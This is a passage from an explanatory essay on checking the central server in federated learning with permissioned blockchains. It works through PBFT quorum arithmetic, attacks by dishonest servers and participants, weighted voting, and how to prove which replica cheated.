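# Permissioned blockchains as a check on the central server in distributed machine learning

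## What can go wrong in distributed training, and what a permissioned blockchain is

Distributed machine learning trains one model on several computers at once, each working on its own share of the data. In one branch, federated learning, the computers belong to separate owners, such as hospitals, banks or phone users, who keep their own data. Each participant trains a copy of the model locally and sends a central server only an update. The update is either the copy's changed weights or a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error changes with each weight. The server combines the updates into a single aggregate and uses it to change the shared model.

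This leaves one machine in control of the outcome. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where they conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". One remedy, first proposed in about 2018, is to use a permissioned blockchain to replace the server or check its work. A permissioned blockchain is an append-only record that several known organisations jointly keep and vote on.

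### One round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. At the start of round $r$ the server sends the current weights $w_r$ to the participants, often to a random fraction of them. Each one improves the model on its own data by gradient descent, repeatedly replacing $w$ with $w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Participant $k$ then returns its new weights $w_{r+1}^{k}$. If all $K$ participants take part, and participant $k$ holds $m_k$ of the $m$ training examples, the server computes

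$$w_{r+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k}{m}\, w_{r+1}^{k}$$

and sends out the result as the starting point for the next round. When each participant takes only a single step, the server can equally well average the gradients and take the step itself, which is why an update can be either weights or a gradient.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, hold 100, 300 and 600 scans and train a model with one weight. The weight starts at 2.0, the step size is 0.1, and the hospitals' gradients are 4, 2 and −1. After one step their local weights are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1. The server averages these in proportion to the number of scans each hospital holds: 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.96. A real server does the same sum for every weight in the model, and a small digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 weights.

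Hospital A knows its own 1.6 and receives 1.96. Had it received 1.75 instead, nothing in its possession would contradict that number.

### What a dishonest server can do

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) give overlapping accounts of how a server can corrupt the aggregate. The following list combines them with other ways a server can cause harm.

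- It can compute the aggregate wrongly. If it gives the three hospitals equal weight, the result is 1.83.
- It can drop or replace updates. Without C, which holds 60% of the data, the average is 1.75. If the server puts 5.0 in place of C's 2.1, the average is 3.70.
- It can send different models to different participants, for instance 1.96 to A and 1.75 to B. The general name for sending conflicting statements to different parties is equivocation. A and B then train the next round from different starting points, and neither notices unless they compare what they received.
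- It can rewrite the record later. If the finished model misreads scans and an investigator asks which updates went into it, the only log may be the one on the server.
- It can try to learn private data. Updates leak information about the data behind them, and *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a server that alters the model it sends out so as to extract more, while the participants apply it unchecked.

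A shared ledger mainly helps with the first four problems. It does little to protect the privacy of the data and can even weaken it, since more machines may see the updates.

### What dishonest participants can do

Participants can also do damage, even when the server is honest. A participant can corrupt its own training data, for example by mislabelling it, or craft a harmful update directly. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, which is wrong behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Participants can also collude. Some of the harm is accidental. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) tests participants that add random noise to their weights or flip the weights' signs, as well as participants that send random weights because a data pipeline broke or local training failed. The term "Byzantine" describes any party that behaves arbitrarily,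 whether through malice or malfunction.

Plain averaging does not limit the harm one participant can do. In the example, B and C together contribute 0.54 + 1.26 = 1.80 to the average. Hospital A has a tenth of the data, so it can bring the shared weight to zero by sending −18. An honest server will compute that zero, and so will any blockchain that guarantees only that the average is correct. Designers therefore need a separate defence. This is usually robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits the influence of a harmful minority.

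The two problems interact because a dishonest server that is allowed to discard suspicious updates can use this as an excuse to drop honest ones. Kasyap and colleagues note that a compromised server could also favour updates from participants it colludes with. This is presumably why Lesaignoux and colleagues include tampering with similarity scores, thresholds and selection decisions, as well as giving a false final sum, among the ways the server could deviate.

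### Why nobody can quietly change a signed record

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length; the widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. Changing one digit of one weight in a model update produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash of a few dozen bytes can therefore identify an update of many megabytes.

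A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The sender computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot forge it. If hospital C signs the hash of its update together with the round number, the server can no longer pass off 5.0 as C's contribution or reuse what C sent a month ago. The server can still leave C out, because signatures don't reveal that a message is missing.

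A Merkle tree condenses many hashes into one. The record-keeper hashes the updates, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. Any change to any update changes the root. To convince hospital A that its update is among 1,000 under a given root, the record-keeper sends the ten or so neighbouring hashes on the path from A's update to the top, and A recomputes the root from them without seeing anyone else's update. (This shows that the update is in the record. Whether it is also in the average is another matter.)

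A blockchain groups signed entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block. Altering an update from round 12 changes the root in block 12 and therefore that block's hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in block 13. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to a signed chain of documents from 1991, which Bitcoin's design combined with other techniques in 2008.

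A server that holds the only copy of the chain can still delete an entry from block 12 and rebuild every later block in moments, because hashes take little computation. The links expose the change only to someone who kept an independent copy of a later hash. Yaga and colleagues' definition separates tamper evidence, which the links provide, from tamper resistance, which grows as new blocks make older ones harder to modify. Unlike a signed log alone, a blockchain has a set of separate machines, called replicas, that each hold a copy and must agree before adding an entry. The protection this gives depends on who runs the replicas and how they agree.

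### Open and permissioned blockchains

Anyone may run a replica in an open blockchain such as Bitcoin, whereas in a permissioned blockchain the replicas are known and someone has admitted each of them by name. *Machine Learning in/for Blockchain* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2019) divides permissioned blockchains into private chains, which one organisation runs, and consortium chains, which several selected members run. Only consortium chains are of much use for checking a central server, because a private chain still leaves a single operator in control, while adding complexity.

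The difference matters because an attacker who can create identities freely can vote many times. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, state as a lemma that such an attacker can satisfy any rule that only counts distinct supporters. To prevent this, a system must either make influence hard to acquire or fix the list of voters in advance.

Bitcoin uses a scheme called proof of work. To add a block, a machine must find an input whose hash falls below a target value, which it can do only by trial and error, so influence depends on computing power and not on how many names a participant uses. This trial and error takes a lot of electricity. According to analyses that Li and Dahmani cite, Bitcoin alone uses more in a year than Sweden, whose use they give as 131.79 terawatt-hours. Ethereum, another large open blockchain, abandoned proof of work in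 2022 and cut its power demand by at least 99.84%.

A consortium chain has a fixed list of voters. Four hospitals that have exchanged public keys can require three signatures on every entry, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing a fifth hospital. Chen and colleagues rate consortium chains high on efficiency and public ones low, but they also note that consortium members could tamper with the record, whereas public chains are "nearly impossible to fake". The warning is fair, because when the list of voters is short, a few colluding members can approve any entry they like.

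### From puzzles to votes

The early designs for machine learning used the puzzle anyway. *When Machine Learning Meets Blockchain* (2018) proposed LearningChain, a system with no trusted central server, and implemented it on Ethereum, which then ran on proof of work. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Data holders and computing nodes connect in a peer-to-peer network. The data holders, under pseudonyms, compute gradients, add random noise to protect their data, and broadcast the results to every computing node. The computing nodes then race to solve the puzzle. The winner combines the gradients with a rule meant to resist Byzantine participants, updates the model, and adds a block with the outcome to the chain.

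Bouhata and colleagues object to the energy that proof of work uses. Another problem is that solving the puzzle only shows that a machine has used computing power, so a machine can solve it and still average the gradients incorrectly. One machine still computes the aggregate in each round, although the puzzle determines which one, and a false aggregate gets through unless other nodes redo the sum and reject the block. Proof of work also settles slowly. Two machines can solve the puzzle at nearly the same time, and the network later discards one of the two blocks. This is a problem for training because every participant needs to know the current model before starting the next round.

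The puzzle is also unnecessary in a consortium, where a list of members is enough to keep out fake voters. *ModelChain* (2018), a design in which medical sites take turns training a shared model, ran on a private blockchain with a closed membership but still built its method for choosing the next site on proof of work. TCLearn, a later system that Bouhata and colleagues also review, relies on known membership instead. The members of a coalition use a Byzantine agreement protocol to validate each new version of the model before it goes on the chain. Designs of this type commonly use practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), a voting protocol in which $3t + 1$ replicas reach agreement even if $t$ of them are faulty.

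Some designs still use proof of work. *SEDULity* (2025) continues a line of work that replaces the hash puzzle with model training, so that the computing power does something useful. The training there helps secure an open blockchain, whereas the consortium designs use a blockchain to secure the training. Li and Dahmani's protocol belongs with the open designs, though it limits who can vote by requiring deposits of money, and it explicitly excludes the case of several parties training the same model.

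A fixed list of members also doesn't guarantee protection against dishonest ones. Hyperledger Fabric, a well-known software package for permissioned blockchains, uses a group of servers to put entries in order. Before version 3.0, that group could tolerate crashes but not malicious behaviour. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* explains that in such a system, one node that breaks the protocol can make others see entries in a different order. In a training consortium, two hospitals could then disagree about which model is current, which is the equivocation problem again. Version 3.0 added an ordering service that tolerates malicious behaviour by fewer than a third of the parties running it. But as of mid-2026, the long-term release for production users was still version 2.5, so a system described as a permissioned blockchain may have no defence against a malicious replica.

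### Preventing, detecting and proving

Papers in this area tend to promise security, verifiability or auditability, and the words can cover quite different aims.

Prevention means that a false aggregate never takes effect. Suppose one of four replicas proposes 1.75 as the average of the three hospitals' updates. The others recompute it from the same updates, get 1.96 and refuse to sign, so no participant trains on the wrong number. This works only while enough replicas are honest and recompute the average.

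Detection means finding out that something has gone wrong. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold overlapping pieces of the data to be added up and compare hashes of their results. If one server slips in an error, the hashes disagree. Lesaignoux and colleagues likewise aim for a server that cannot deviate without auditors noticing. Detection often takes fewer resources than prevention, but its value depends on timing. If an auditor takes twenty rounds to find the false 1.75, the participants will have built all that training on it.

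Proving who caused a fault requires still more, because the evidence must convince an outsider who did not see it happen. Even within one system, detecting a fault and identifying who caused it can require separate mechanisms. Bouhata and colleagues describe a scheme by Gupta and Vaidya for dealing with faulty participants, in which the server runs an error-detecting check and does the extra computation needed to identify the culprit only if that check fails.

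Some offences are harder to prove than others. Equivocation is easy to prove. If a server signs "round 12, aggregate 1.96" for A and "round 12, aggregate 1.75" for B, a judge needs only the two signed messages and the server's public key. A single signed 1.75 is weaker evidence, because the judge must also establish which updates the server was supposed to average and then redo the calculation. A dropped update may leave no evidence, because the server signed nothing about it. Unless C holds a signed receipt, the judge can't tell whether C really sent the update.

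Penalties need proof of who cheated. *DeepChain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2018) makes participants put down deposits, which the system takes from those who cheat and gives to the honest ones. Without that proof, the system could take money from the wrong party. A voting group can block every false aggregate and still be unable to show an outsider which of its members proposed them.

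## Replacing the central server with a group that votes

The usual voting protocol in these designs is PBFT. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented it as a way to run an ordinary service, such as a file server, on several machines so that it keeps working if attackers take over some of them. Each machine, called a replica, runs the same program and processes the same requests in the same order. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state and request always give the same result, honest replicas that start out identical stay identical. The hard part is agreeing on the order when up to $t$ replicas may send anything to anyone and the network may lose or delay messages.

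### How the replicas reach a decision

PBFT runs in numbered periods called views, each with one leader. The replicas take turns as leader in a fixed order. A client, which in distributed training is a participant, sends the leader a signed request, and four phases follow.

1. In the pre-prepare phase, the leader gives the request the next sequence number and sends the other replicas a signed message with the view, the number and the request's hash. A replica accepts this only if it has not already accepted a different hash for the same view and number.
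2. In the prepare phase, each replica that accepted the proposal sends a matching signed message to all the others. A replica has "prepared" the request once it holds the leader's message and $2t$ matching prepare messages, so that $2t + 1$ replicas, counting the leader, back the proposal.
3. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others so. Once a replica holds $2t + 1$ commit messages, its own included, it treats the decision as final and carries out the request.
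4. In the reply phase, every replica sends its result directly to the client. The client accepts a result when $t + 1$ replicas have sent the same one, since at least one of them must be honest.

With four replicas and $t = 1$, a proposal needs support from three replicas in each of the prepare and commit phases, and the client needs two matching replies.

A faulty leader can stop sending messages or send bad ones, so each replica starts a timer when it learns of a request. If the timer runs out before the replica executes the request, the replica stops taking part in the current view and sends a view-change message, which lists the requests it has prepared and includes the signed messages that prove it. The next leader needs view-change messages from $2t + 1$ replicas, including itself. It must propose again every request those messages show as prepared, under the same numbers, and fill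 any gaps with empty requests. The other replicas repeat this selection before they accept the new view.

Faulty replicas can't force endless view changes, because a change needs requests from at least $t + 1$ replicas. They can waste time while leading, but the rotation limits them to $t$ views in a row. The waiting time doubles with each failed view, so an honest leader eventually has enough time to finish, provided network delays don't keep growing forever. A slow network can delay PBFT's decisions but cannot make honest replicas reach conflicting ones.

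### Why the group needs 3t + 1 members

A replica cannot distinguish a dead machine from a slow one. Since $t$ replicas may never answer, the group must be able to act on $n - t$ answers. But the $t$ missing replicas might be honest and just slow, in which case $t$ of the answers received could come from faulty replicas.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) derives the minimum number of replicas, $n$, needed to tolerate $t$ faulty ones. If the service stores a value on one set of $n - t$ replicas and someone later reads it from another set of $n - t$, the two sets may share only $n - 2t$ members. Up to $t$ of those may be faulty, which leaves $n - 3t$ honest replicas that both stored the value and answered the reader. There must be at least one such replica, so $n$ must be at least $3t + 1$.

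With exactly $3t + 1$ replicas, each set has $2t + 1$ members, and any two sets share at least

$$(2t+1) + (2t+1) - (3t+1) = t + 1$$

of them. At most $t$ replicas are faulty, so at least one shared member is honest. An honest replica backs only one proposal for a given view and number. Two conflicting proposals therefore cannot both collect $2t + 1$ backers.

Three replicas are not enough to tolerate one faulty member. The group would have to act on two answers, because the faulty member might not reply. If replica 1 were faulty, it could approve an average of 1.96 with replica 2 and an average of 1.75 with replica 3. With four replicas, approval takes three, and any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is not faulty. A fifth or sixth replica adds messages without letting the group tolerate more faults. Tolerating two faults ($t = 2$) takes seven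 replicas.

The overlap also explains why the commit phase is needed. If replicas acted as soon as they had prepared a request, replica 3 might collect its prepare messages, adopt 1.96 and then lose its connection. Suppose the next leader then receives reports from replicas 1, 2 and 4. Replicas 2 and 4 are honest but have not yet received enough prepare messages, and replica 1 is faulty and omits the request from its report. The new leader could then put 1.75 in the same slot.

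Under the full protocol, replica 3 waits until $2t + 1$ replicas confirm they have prepared the request. At least $t + 1$ of these are honest. The next leader must hear from $2t + 1$ replicas. Since $(t + 1) + (2t + 1)$ is one more than the size of the group, at least one honest replica that prepared the request will report it.

### Putting the calculation before the vote

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the replicas vote on the order of requests, and each then computes the result itself. In *Trustworthy Federated Learning via Blockchain*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) reverse these steps for training by having the leader compute the aggregate first and the other replicas check it before they vote. The replicas in this design are edge servers, computers placed near the users, and the participants are devices that connect to them over a wireless network.

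The role of leader rotates among the replicas, so everyone knows who will lead at the start of a round. The participants train locally and send the leader their signed weights. The leader checks the signatures and combines the weights with multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule that leaves out updates far from the rest. It then puts all the updates and the aggregate into one block, which it sends to the other replicas as its pre-prepare message. They check every signature and recompute the aggregate from the updates in the block. If the result matches, they go through the prepare and commit phases and add the block to the chain. If it doesn't, they ignore the block, choose another leader and restart the round.

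The three hospitals from the earlier example now use four replicas, with plain weighted averaging instead of multi-Krum. They send their weights of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1 to replica 1, the leader. The correct weighted average is 1.96, but replica 1 is dishonest and writes 1.75 into the block.

Replicas 2, 3 and 4 find the signatures valid but compute an average of 1.96, so they send no prepare messages for the false average. It has one backer and needs three. When their timers run out, the three honest replicas send view-change messages and replica 2 takes over. None of those messages contains a prepared block, so replica 2 does not have to repeat the old proposal. It obtains the updates, proposes 1.96 and gets matching votes from replicas 3 and 4. Those three backers are enough whatever replica 1 does, so the attack delays the hospitals by only one timeout.

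Replicas that recompute the average would not catch a leader that left C's update out of the block, because 1.75 is the correct average of A and B. The replicas also need a way to agree on the inputs.

Yang and colleagues' design also has a weakness at the end of the round. The replicas send their replies to the leader, and the participants then download the model from the leader alone, whereas Castro and Liskov's client compares replies from several replicas. A dishonest leader could let the group approve 1.96 and still send 1.75 to hospital A, which would have no way of noticing. A simple fix is for A to also request a quorum certificate, here three replicas' signatures on the hash of the approved model, and check it against the model it receives.

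### What the attack tests measured

Yang and colleagues simulated four replicas, enough to tolerate one faulty replica. Their main test used ten participants and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each participant held 6,000 randomly assigned training images, and training ran for 100 rounds. Malicious participants sent random weights drawn from a normal distribution. They compared their system with an ordinary central server running federated averaging. The table gives the percentage of test images that each final model classified correctly.

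| Malicious participants, of 10 | Central server, plain averaging | Four replicas, multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.92 | 97.93 |
| 1 | 95.59 | 97.63 |
| 2 | 92.38 | 97.93 |
| 3 | 89.67 | 97.80 |
| 4 | 86.42 | 97.90 |
| 5 | 11.35 | 93.74 |
| 6 | 11.35 | 88.14 |
| 7 | 11.35 | 11.35 |

A model scores 11.35% on this test by answering "1" to every image, so the runs that ended there had failed completely.

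The two systems in the table differ in two ways, but multi-Krum almost certainly accounts for the whole gap in accuracy. PBFT only keeps the honest replicas consistent, and as Castro and Liskov point out, a faulty client can still write garbage into a shared file. A single honest server running multi-Krum on the same updates should get the same accuracies as the four replicas.

Random weights are also easy to filter out because the malicious updates are far from the honest ones and from each other. This probably explains why the system still reached 88.14% with a malicious majority. Attackers who agreed on one harmful update would instead form a tight cluster. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where their system with 40% malicious participants stayed close to ordinary federated learning with none.

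The heart-activity test is less encouraging. The task was to tell low stress from high stress using readings from 26 people. Twenty were participants, each with their own data, and the other six supplied the test data. Yang and colleagues made two of the twenty participants (10%) malicious. They report that their system resisted the attack well, but they plotted the results without stating the accuracies. They explain that they show only the 10% case because the test loss diverged with more malicious participants, and they don't say whether this happened to both systems. If it did, their defence failed somewhere above 10% when each participant's data came from a different person, although it had held at 40% when the data were divided at random.

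Yang and colleagues report no accuracy from any run that included a malicious server. Their abstract lists resistance to such servers among the simulation results, but they support this claim only by arguing from PBFT's design, which lets up to a third of the replicas misbehave without breaking the agreement. That argument is sound for the vote but doesn't cover the download from the leader, a gap that a test with one malicious leader might have exposed.

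### When more than t replicas are faulty

Yang and colleagues say it is "almost impossible" for more than a third of a group's servers to be malicious, because each server needs authorisation to join. But authorisation does little against an intruder who exploits the same software flaw on every replica. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they recommend different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators to make this plausible. A consortium that installs the same package everywhere loses part of this protection, so it helps to work out what an attacker can do with each additional replica.

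The group can no longer make decisions once $t + 1$ faulty replicas go silent, because the remaining $2t$ are one short of the number needed. In a group of four, two silent replicas halt the training until someone repairs or replaces one.

Two faulty replicas can also split the group. Suppose the leader prepares two blocks for round 12, one with the updates of A, B and C and the average 1.96, and the other with only those of A and B and the average 1.75. Both calculations are correct, so an honest replica will sign whichever block reaches it first. Each block needs three signatures, so certifying both takes six. If only the leader is faulty, it signs both blocks and the three honest replicas sign one each, which makes five. If replicas 1 and 2 are both faulty, they can each sign both blocks. Replica 3 then adds the third signature for 1.96, and replica 4 adds the third for 1.75.

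Two conflicting certificates need $2(2t + 1) = 4t + 2$ signatures. If $f$ of the $3t + 1$ replicas are faulty, each honest replica signs once and each faulty one can sign twice, so $3t + 1 + f$ signatures are available. The attack becomes possible when $f$ reaches $t + 1$. Hospitals A and B can then hold different models, each with a valid certificate and a history that passes every check.

The split doesn't need a dishonest leader at the second step. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces a version that runs across several views. Suppose there are four replicas, and replicas 1 and 2 are faulty. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 commit the block with 1.96, and replica 3 acts on it while replica 4 is cut off. Later, replica 4 becomes leader and receives view-change messages from replicas 1 and 2 that omit the committed block. Replica 3's message arrives late. Replica 4 follows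 the rules and proposes a different block for the same round, which replicas 1 and 2 help to certify. The faulty replicas leave signed traces in such an attack, which can serve as proof of guilt.

A certificate on a false calculation is harder to get. If honest replicas recompute the aggregate before they vote, none of them will sign 1.75 as the average of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1, so all $2t + 1$ signatures must come from faulty replicas, which means three in a group of four. If honest replicas sign without recomputing, a single faulty leader can get a false result certified.

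But a participant who never asks for the certificate doesn't get this protection. Under the standard PBFT rule, the participant accepts any result that $t + 1$ replicas send. If two of the four replicas are faulty, they can both send hospital A the number 1.75, and A will accept it even though the group never approved it.

| What the attacker achieves | Faulty replicas needed | Of 4 | Of 7 | Of 10 |
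|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools a participant that trusts the leader's download | 1, as leader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certifies a false aggregate if nobody recomputes | 1, as leader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stalls the group | $t + 1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Splits the group between two histories | $t + 1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fools a participant that accepts $t + 1$ replies | $t + 1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Certifies a false aggregate although honest replicas recompute | $2t + 1$ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

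The participant's rule is easy to make stricter. In *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007), clients wait for $2t + 1$ matching replies, so at least one reply comes from an honest replica even if up to $2t$ replicas are faulty. When at most $t$ are faulty, clients can still get enough replies, because $2t + 1$ honest replicas can answer.

Waiting for more replies does not prevent a split, since each branch can supply $2t + 1$ of them. Li and Mazières limit the damage by adding to each request a hash of the history that the client last saw. An honest replica ignores a request whose hash doesn't match its own record. After a split, a hospital that has accepted a result from one branch can get at most one further update into both. After that, its updates count in only one branch, and members of the other would have a reason to investigate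 the missing contributions. The system may also stop. Li and Mazières show that no guarantee is possible with more than $2t$ faulty replicas unless the group accepts that it may stall even when $t$ or fewer are faulty.

Sheng and colleagues object that this weaker guarantee still allows common attacks such as spending the same money twice. A short-lived split would harm a training consortium less than it would harm a bank, because the consortium can discard one branch and retrain. It would still lose the work done since the split, and any hospital using the discarded branch's model would have to withdraw it.

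### Weighting votes by the quality of past updates

So far every replica has had one vote. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, describe a variant called FL-PBFT, in which participants whose updates are of higher quality receive "proportionally greater influence in the final decision". The leader combines the updates and broadcasts the new model to a voting committee of participants. Each committee member checks the leader's signature and some proof that the training took place, measures the model's accuracy on its own data, and looks for signs of Byzantine behaviour. If the model passes, the member sends a prepare message.

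In Yang and colleagues' design, honest replicas should all get the same answer because they recompute the same average from the same updates. In FL-PBFT, members vote on a model's accuracy, so honest members can disagree when a model that works for most hospitals does badly on the patients of one. In a committee of four, one silent faulty member and one honest dissenter can block a good model. A wrong model may also pass. If the wrong value, 1.75, classifies scans about as well as the correct one, 1.96, the accuracy check gives members no reason to object, and the steps that Rangwala and colleagues list do not include recomputing the average.

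The effect of the weighting is less clear. The pseudocode for FL-PBFT counts $2t + 1$ prepare messages and $2t + 1$ commit messages, all equally. If the pseudocode is right, the extra influence doesn't affect the vote and the overlap argument still holds. If the text is right, the argument needs new numbers, but the text gives no formula for the weights and no upper limit on them.

The condition that the weights must satisfy is easy to derive. Let $W$ be the total weight of all replicas, $Q$ the weight needed for a decision and $F$ the weight of the faulty replicas. Two groups that each reach $Q$ share a weight of at least $2Q - W$. This must exceed $F$ if the overlap is to contain an honest replica. The honest replicas must also be able to decide alone, so $Q$ can be at most $W - F$. Together these give

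$$W > 3F.$$

The faulty replicas must together hold less than a third of the total voting weight. When all votes are equal, this is the familiar rule that fewer than a third of the replicas may be faulty.

Suppose replica 1 belongs to an attacker who sends excellent updates for months and gains weight while the other three replicas stay at 1. A decision needs more than two thirds of the total weight.

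- At weight 2, the total is 5 and a decision needs 4. The honest replicas have 3 between them, so replica 1 can stall the group by itself.
- At weight 4, the total is 7 and a decision needs 5. Replica 1 can reach that with any one honest replica, so it can certify one block with replica 2 and a conflicting block with replica 3. The only member of both groups is the attacker.
- At weight 7, the total is 10 and a decision needs 7. Replica 1 can certify anything it likes, including a false calculation that every honest replica has rejected.

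With equal votes, these attacks would take two, two and three faulty replicas. Here there is never more than one, so the group stays within PBFT's limit of $t = 1$. Keeping the threshold at 3 while the weights grow would be even worse. If all four replicas rose to weight 2, replicas 1 and 2 could reach the threshold on their own, and so could replicas 3 and 4, with no replica in common between the two pairs.

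Weighted voting can be safe if the weights are limited. *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) gives the sufficient condition $W > 3F$, where $W is the total weight and $F$ is the combined weight of the $t$ heaviest replicas, which are the faulty ones in the worst case. In a group of four with $t = 1$, every replica must therefore hold less than a third of the total weight. If three replicas have weight 1, the fourth must stay below 1.5, which leaves little room to reward good work with extra weight.

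WHEAT, a weighted relative of PBFT, adds $\Delta$ spare replicas so that it can give some replicas more voting weight than others. Without spares, all the weights are equal. As *Chasing the Speed of Light* (2023) explains, $2t$ replicas receive weight $1 + \Delta/t$ and the rest keep weight 1. The $t$ heaviest replicas hold $t + \Delta$, which is the largest possible faulty weight, and the total weight is $3(t + \Delta) + 1$, one more than three times that. *AWARE* (2020) gives an example with five replicas and $t = 1$, in which two replicas have weight 2, three have weight 1, and a decision needs 5 of the 7 units. WHEAT gives the extra weight to well-connected replicas to save time, and it remains safe even if all $t$ dishonest replicas are among them.

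The replicas must also agree on the weights. If replica 3 counts replica 1's vote as 4 and replica 4 counts it as 1, they will disagree about which certificates are valid. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) notes that servers cannot transfer voting weight to each other in a system where some may fail and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A PBFT group could get around this by voting on each change of weights as it votes on any other entry, but it would have to wait when the network is slow. Those votes would use the old weights, so an attacker with enough voting weight could block a reduction of its own weight.

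With weighted votes, the group can survive more faulty replicas if those replicas misbehave early and lose influence. For example, two honest replicas of weight 1 and two faulty ones of weight 0.2 satisfy $W > 3F$, although half the group is faulty. This works against broken machines and careless attackers, but there is less reason for confidence against patient ones. *Agentic-SecPBFT* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, describes attackers who calculate how long they must behave well to restore their reputation before they attack again. According to *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), few formal proofs show that voting by reputation gives members an incentive to behave honestly, and few systems use it in production.

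Designs that weight votes by reputation have an explicit extra assumption. *Proof-of-Reputation* (2021) assumes the attacker controls no more than the permitted number of nodes and less than a third of the group's total reputation. RepuCoin, which *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019) reviews, likewise limits both the number of malicious nodes and their share of the voting power. FL-PBFT would need the same second condition, and the quality of past updates is weak evidence that it holds. A hospital with a large, clean set of scans will send good updates whether or not the people who control its replica intend to vote honestly.

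## Proving which server cheated

When replicas reject a false aggregate, training continues with the correct one. But the leader that proposed the false aggregate stays in the group and can propose another on its next turn. To expel or fine the organisation that runs that leader, the other members need proof of which replica was at fault.

*SLC* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) lists the failure to identify Byzantine nodes among the main gaps in earlier blockchain designs for distributed training. It proposes Secure Learning Chain, a permissioned blockchain that combines a filter for harmful updates with a voting protocol called Identifiable PBFT. According to the paper, this protocol defends against malicious central servers, identifies them, and reduces communication. The abstract gives no figures to support these claims and doesn't specify whether "identify" means that the honest replicas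 only agree among themselves on a suspect or that they obtain evidence anyone can check.

### Scores and suspicion

*Outlier Detection in Incentivized Fault Tolerant Blockchain based Federated Machine Learning*, by Dharani and Anitha Kumari, proposes iPBFT (the "i" stands for "incentivized"), which identifies suspect nodes but doesn't prove that they cheated. A node earns one point for each correct commit message. The experiments ran for 100 rounds with 20 transactions in each, so a node that was always correct finished with 2,000 points. The system treats nodes that score below a threshold as faulty. The threshold is a base value plus a tenth of the number of nodes and a tenth of the number of transactions. With ten nodes and 20 transactions, that is the base value plus 3. If there are more faulty nodes than the protocol can tolerate, the system removes the excess and readmits them two rounds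 later. If there are far too many, it cancels the round and goes back to the previous weights.

A score like this can't distinguish a dishonest node from one with a bad connection, since both send few correct messages. The score also depends on who decides what is correct. If "correct" means agreeing with the majority, a dishonest majority can lower the honest nodes' scores. And an outsider who asks why the system expelled a node sees only a low score, which doesn't prove that the node broke a rule.

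*TrustChain* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) describes a system that tests the aggregate itself. The system has no permanent server and picks a participant to act as aggregator in each round. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif point out that most designs check whether an aggregator is trustworthy when they select it, although it could turn malicious afterwards. Their smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) score candidates on past behaviour before selection. After the aggregation, the contracts measure the statistical independence between the participants' updates and the aggregate, and bar the aggregator for several rounds if the result fails a threshold.

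This is better evidence than a count of messages, but it is only grounds for suspicion. An honest aggregator could fail the test in a round with unusual updates, and a dishonest one could pass it by making a small enough change. Suppose the server in the hospital example drops C's update and returns 1.75. That number still depends on the updates from A and B, so a test for dependence might not catch the omission. Barring an aggregator for a few rounds seems a reasonable response to this evidence, because it does little harm if the aggregator is innocent, but confiscating a deposit would be much harder to justify.

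### A leader whose sum is wrong

Recomputing the aggregate gives much firmer evidence. Suppose replica 1 leads round 12 and signs a block containing the three hospitals' weights, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1, and the false average 1.75. Yang and colleagues' replicas would ignore this block and choose another leader. If one of them kept the block, it could later give it to a judge, who would check the leader's and hospitals' signatures, repeat the averaging and get 1.96. The judge wouldn't have to trust that replica, and the check would work however many of the other replicas were faulty.

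The leader's signature must cover the updates as well as the result, since a signed 1.75 alone doesn't show which updates the leader averaged. Signing the block's hash is enough to cover both, but someone must then keep the updates, since nobody can recover them from the hash.

The calculation must also be exactly repeatable, or an honest leader could appear to have cheated because its machine rounded a number differently. The record must state the aggregation rule and any settings that applied to that round.

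A view change does not prove that a server cheated, because a crash or a slow network can also trigger one. The signed view-change messages prove only that replicas asked for a new leader.

### When replicas have signed two histories

The case is harder after the group has split, with some hospitals holding a certified value of 1.96 for round 12 and others holding a certified value of 1.75. Both calculations may be correct, so an investigator has to find out who voted for both values.

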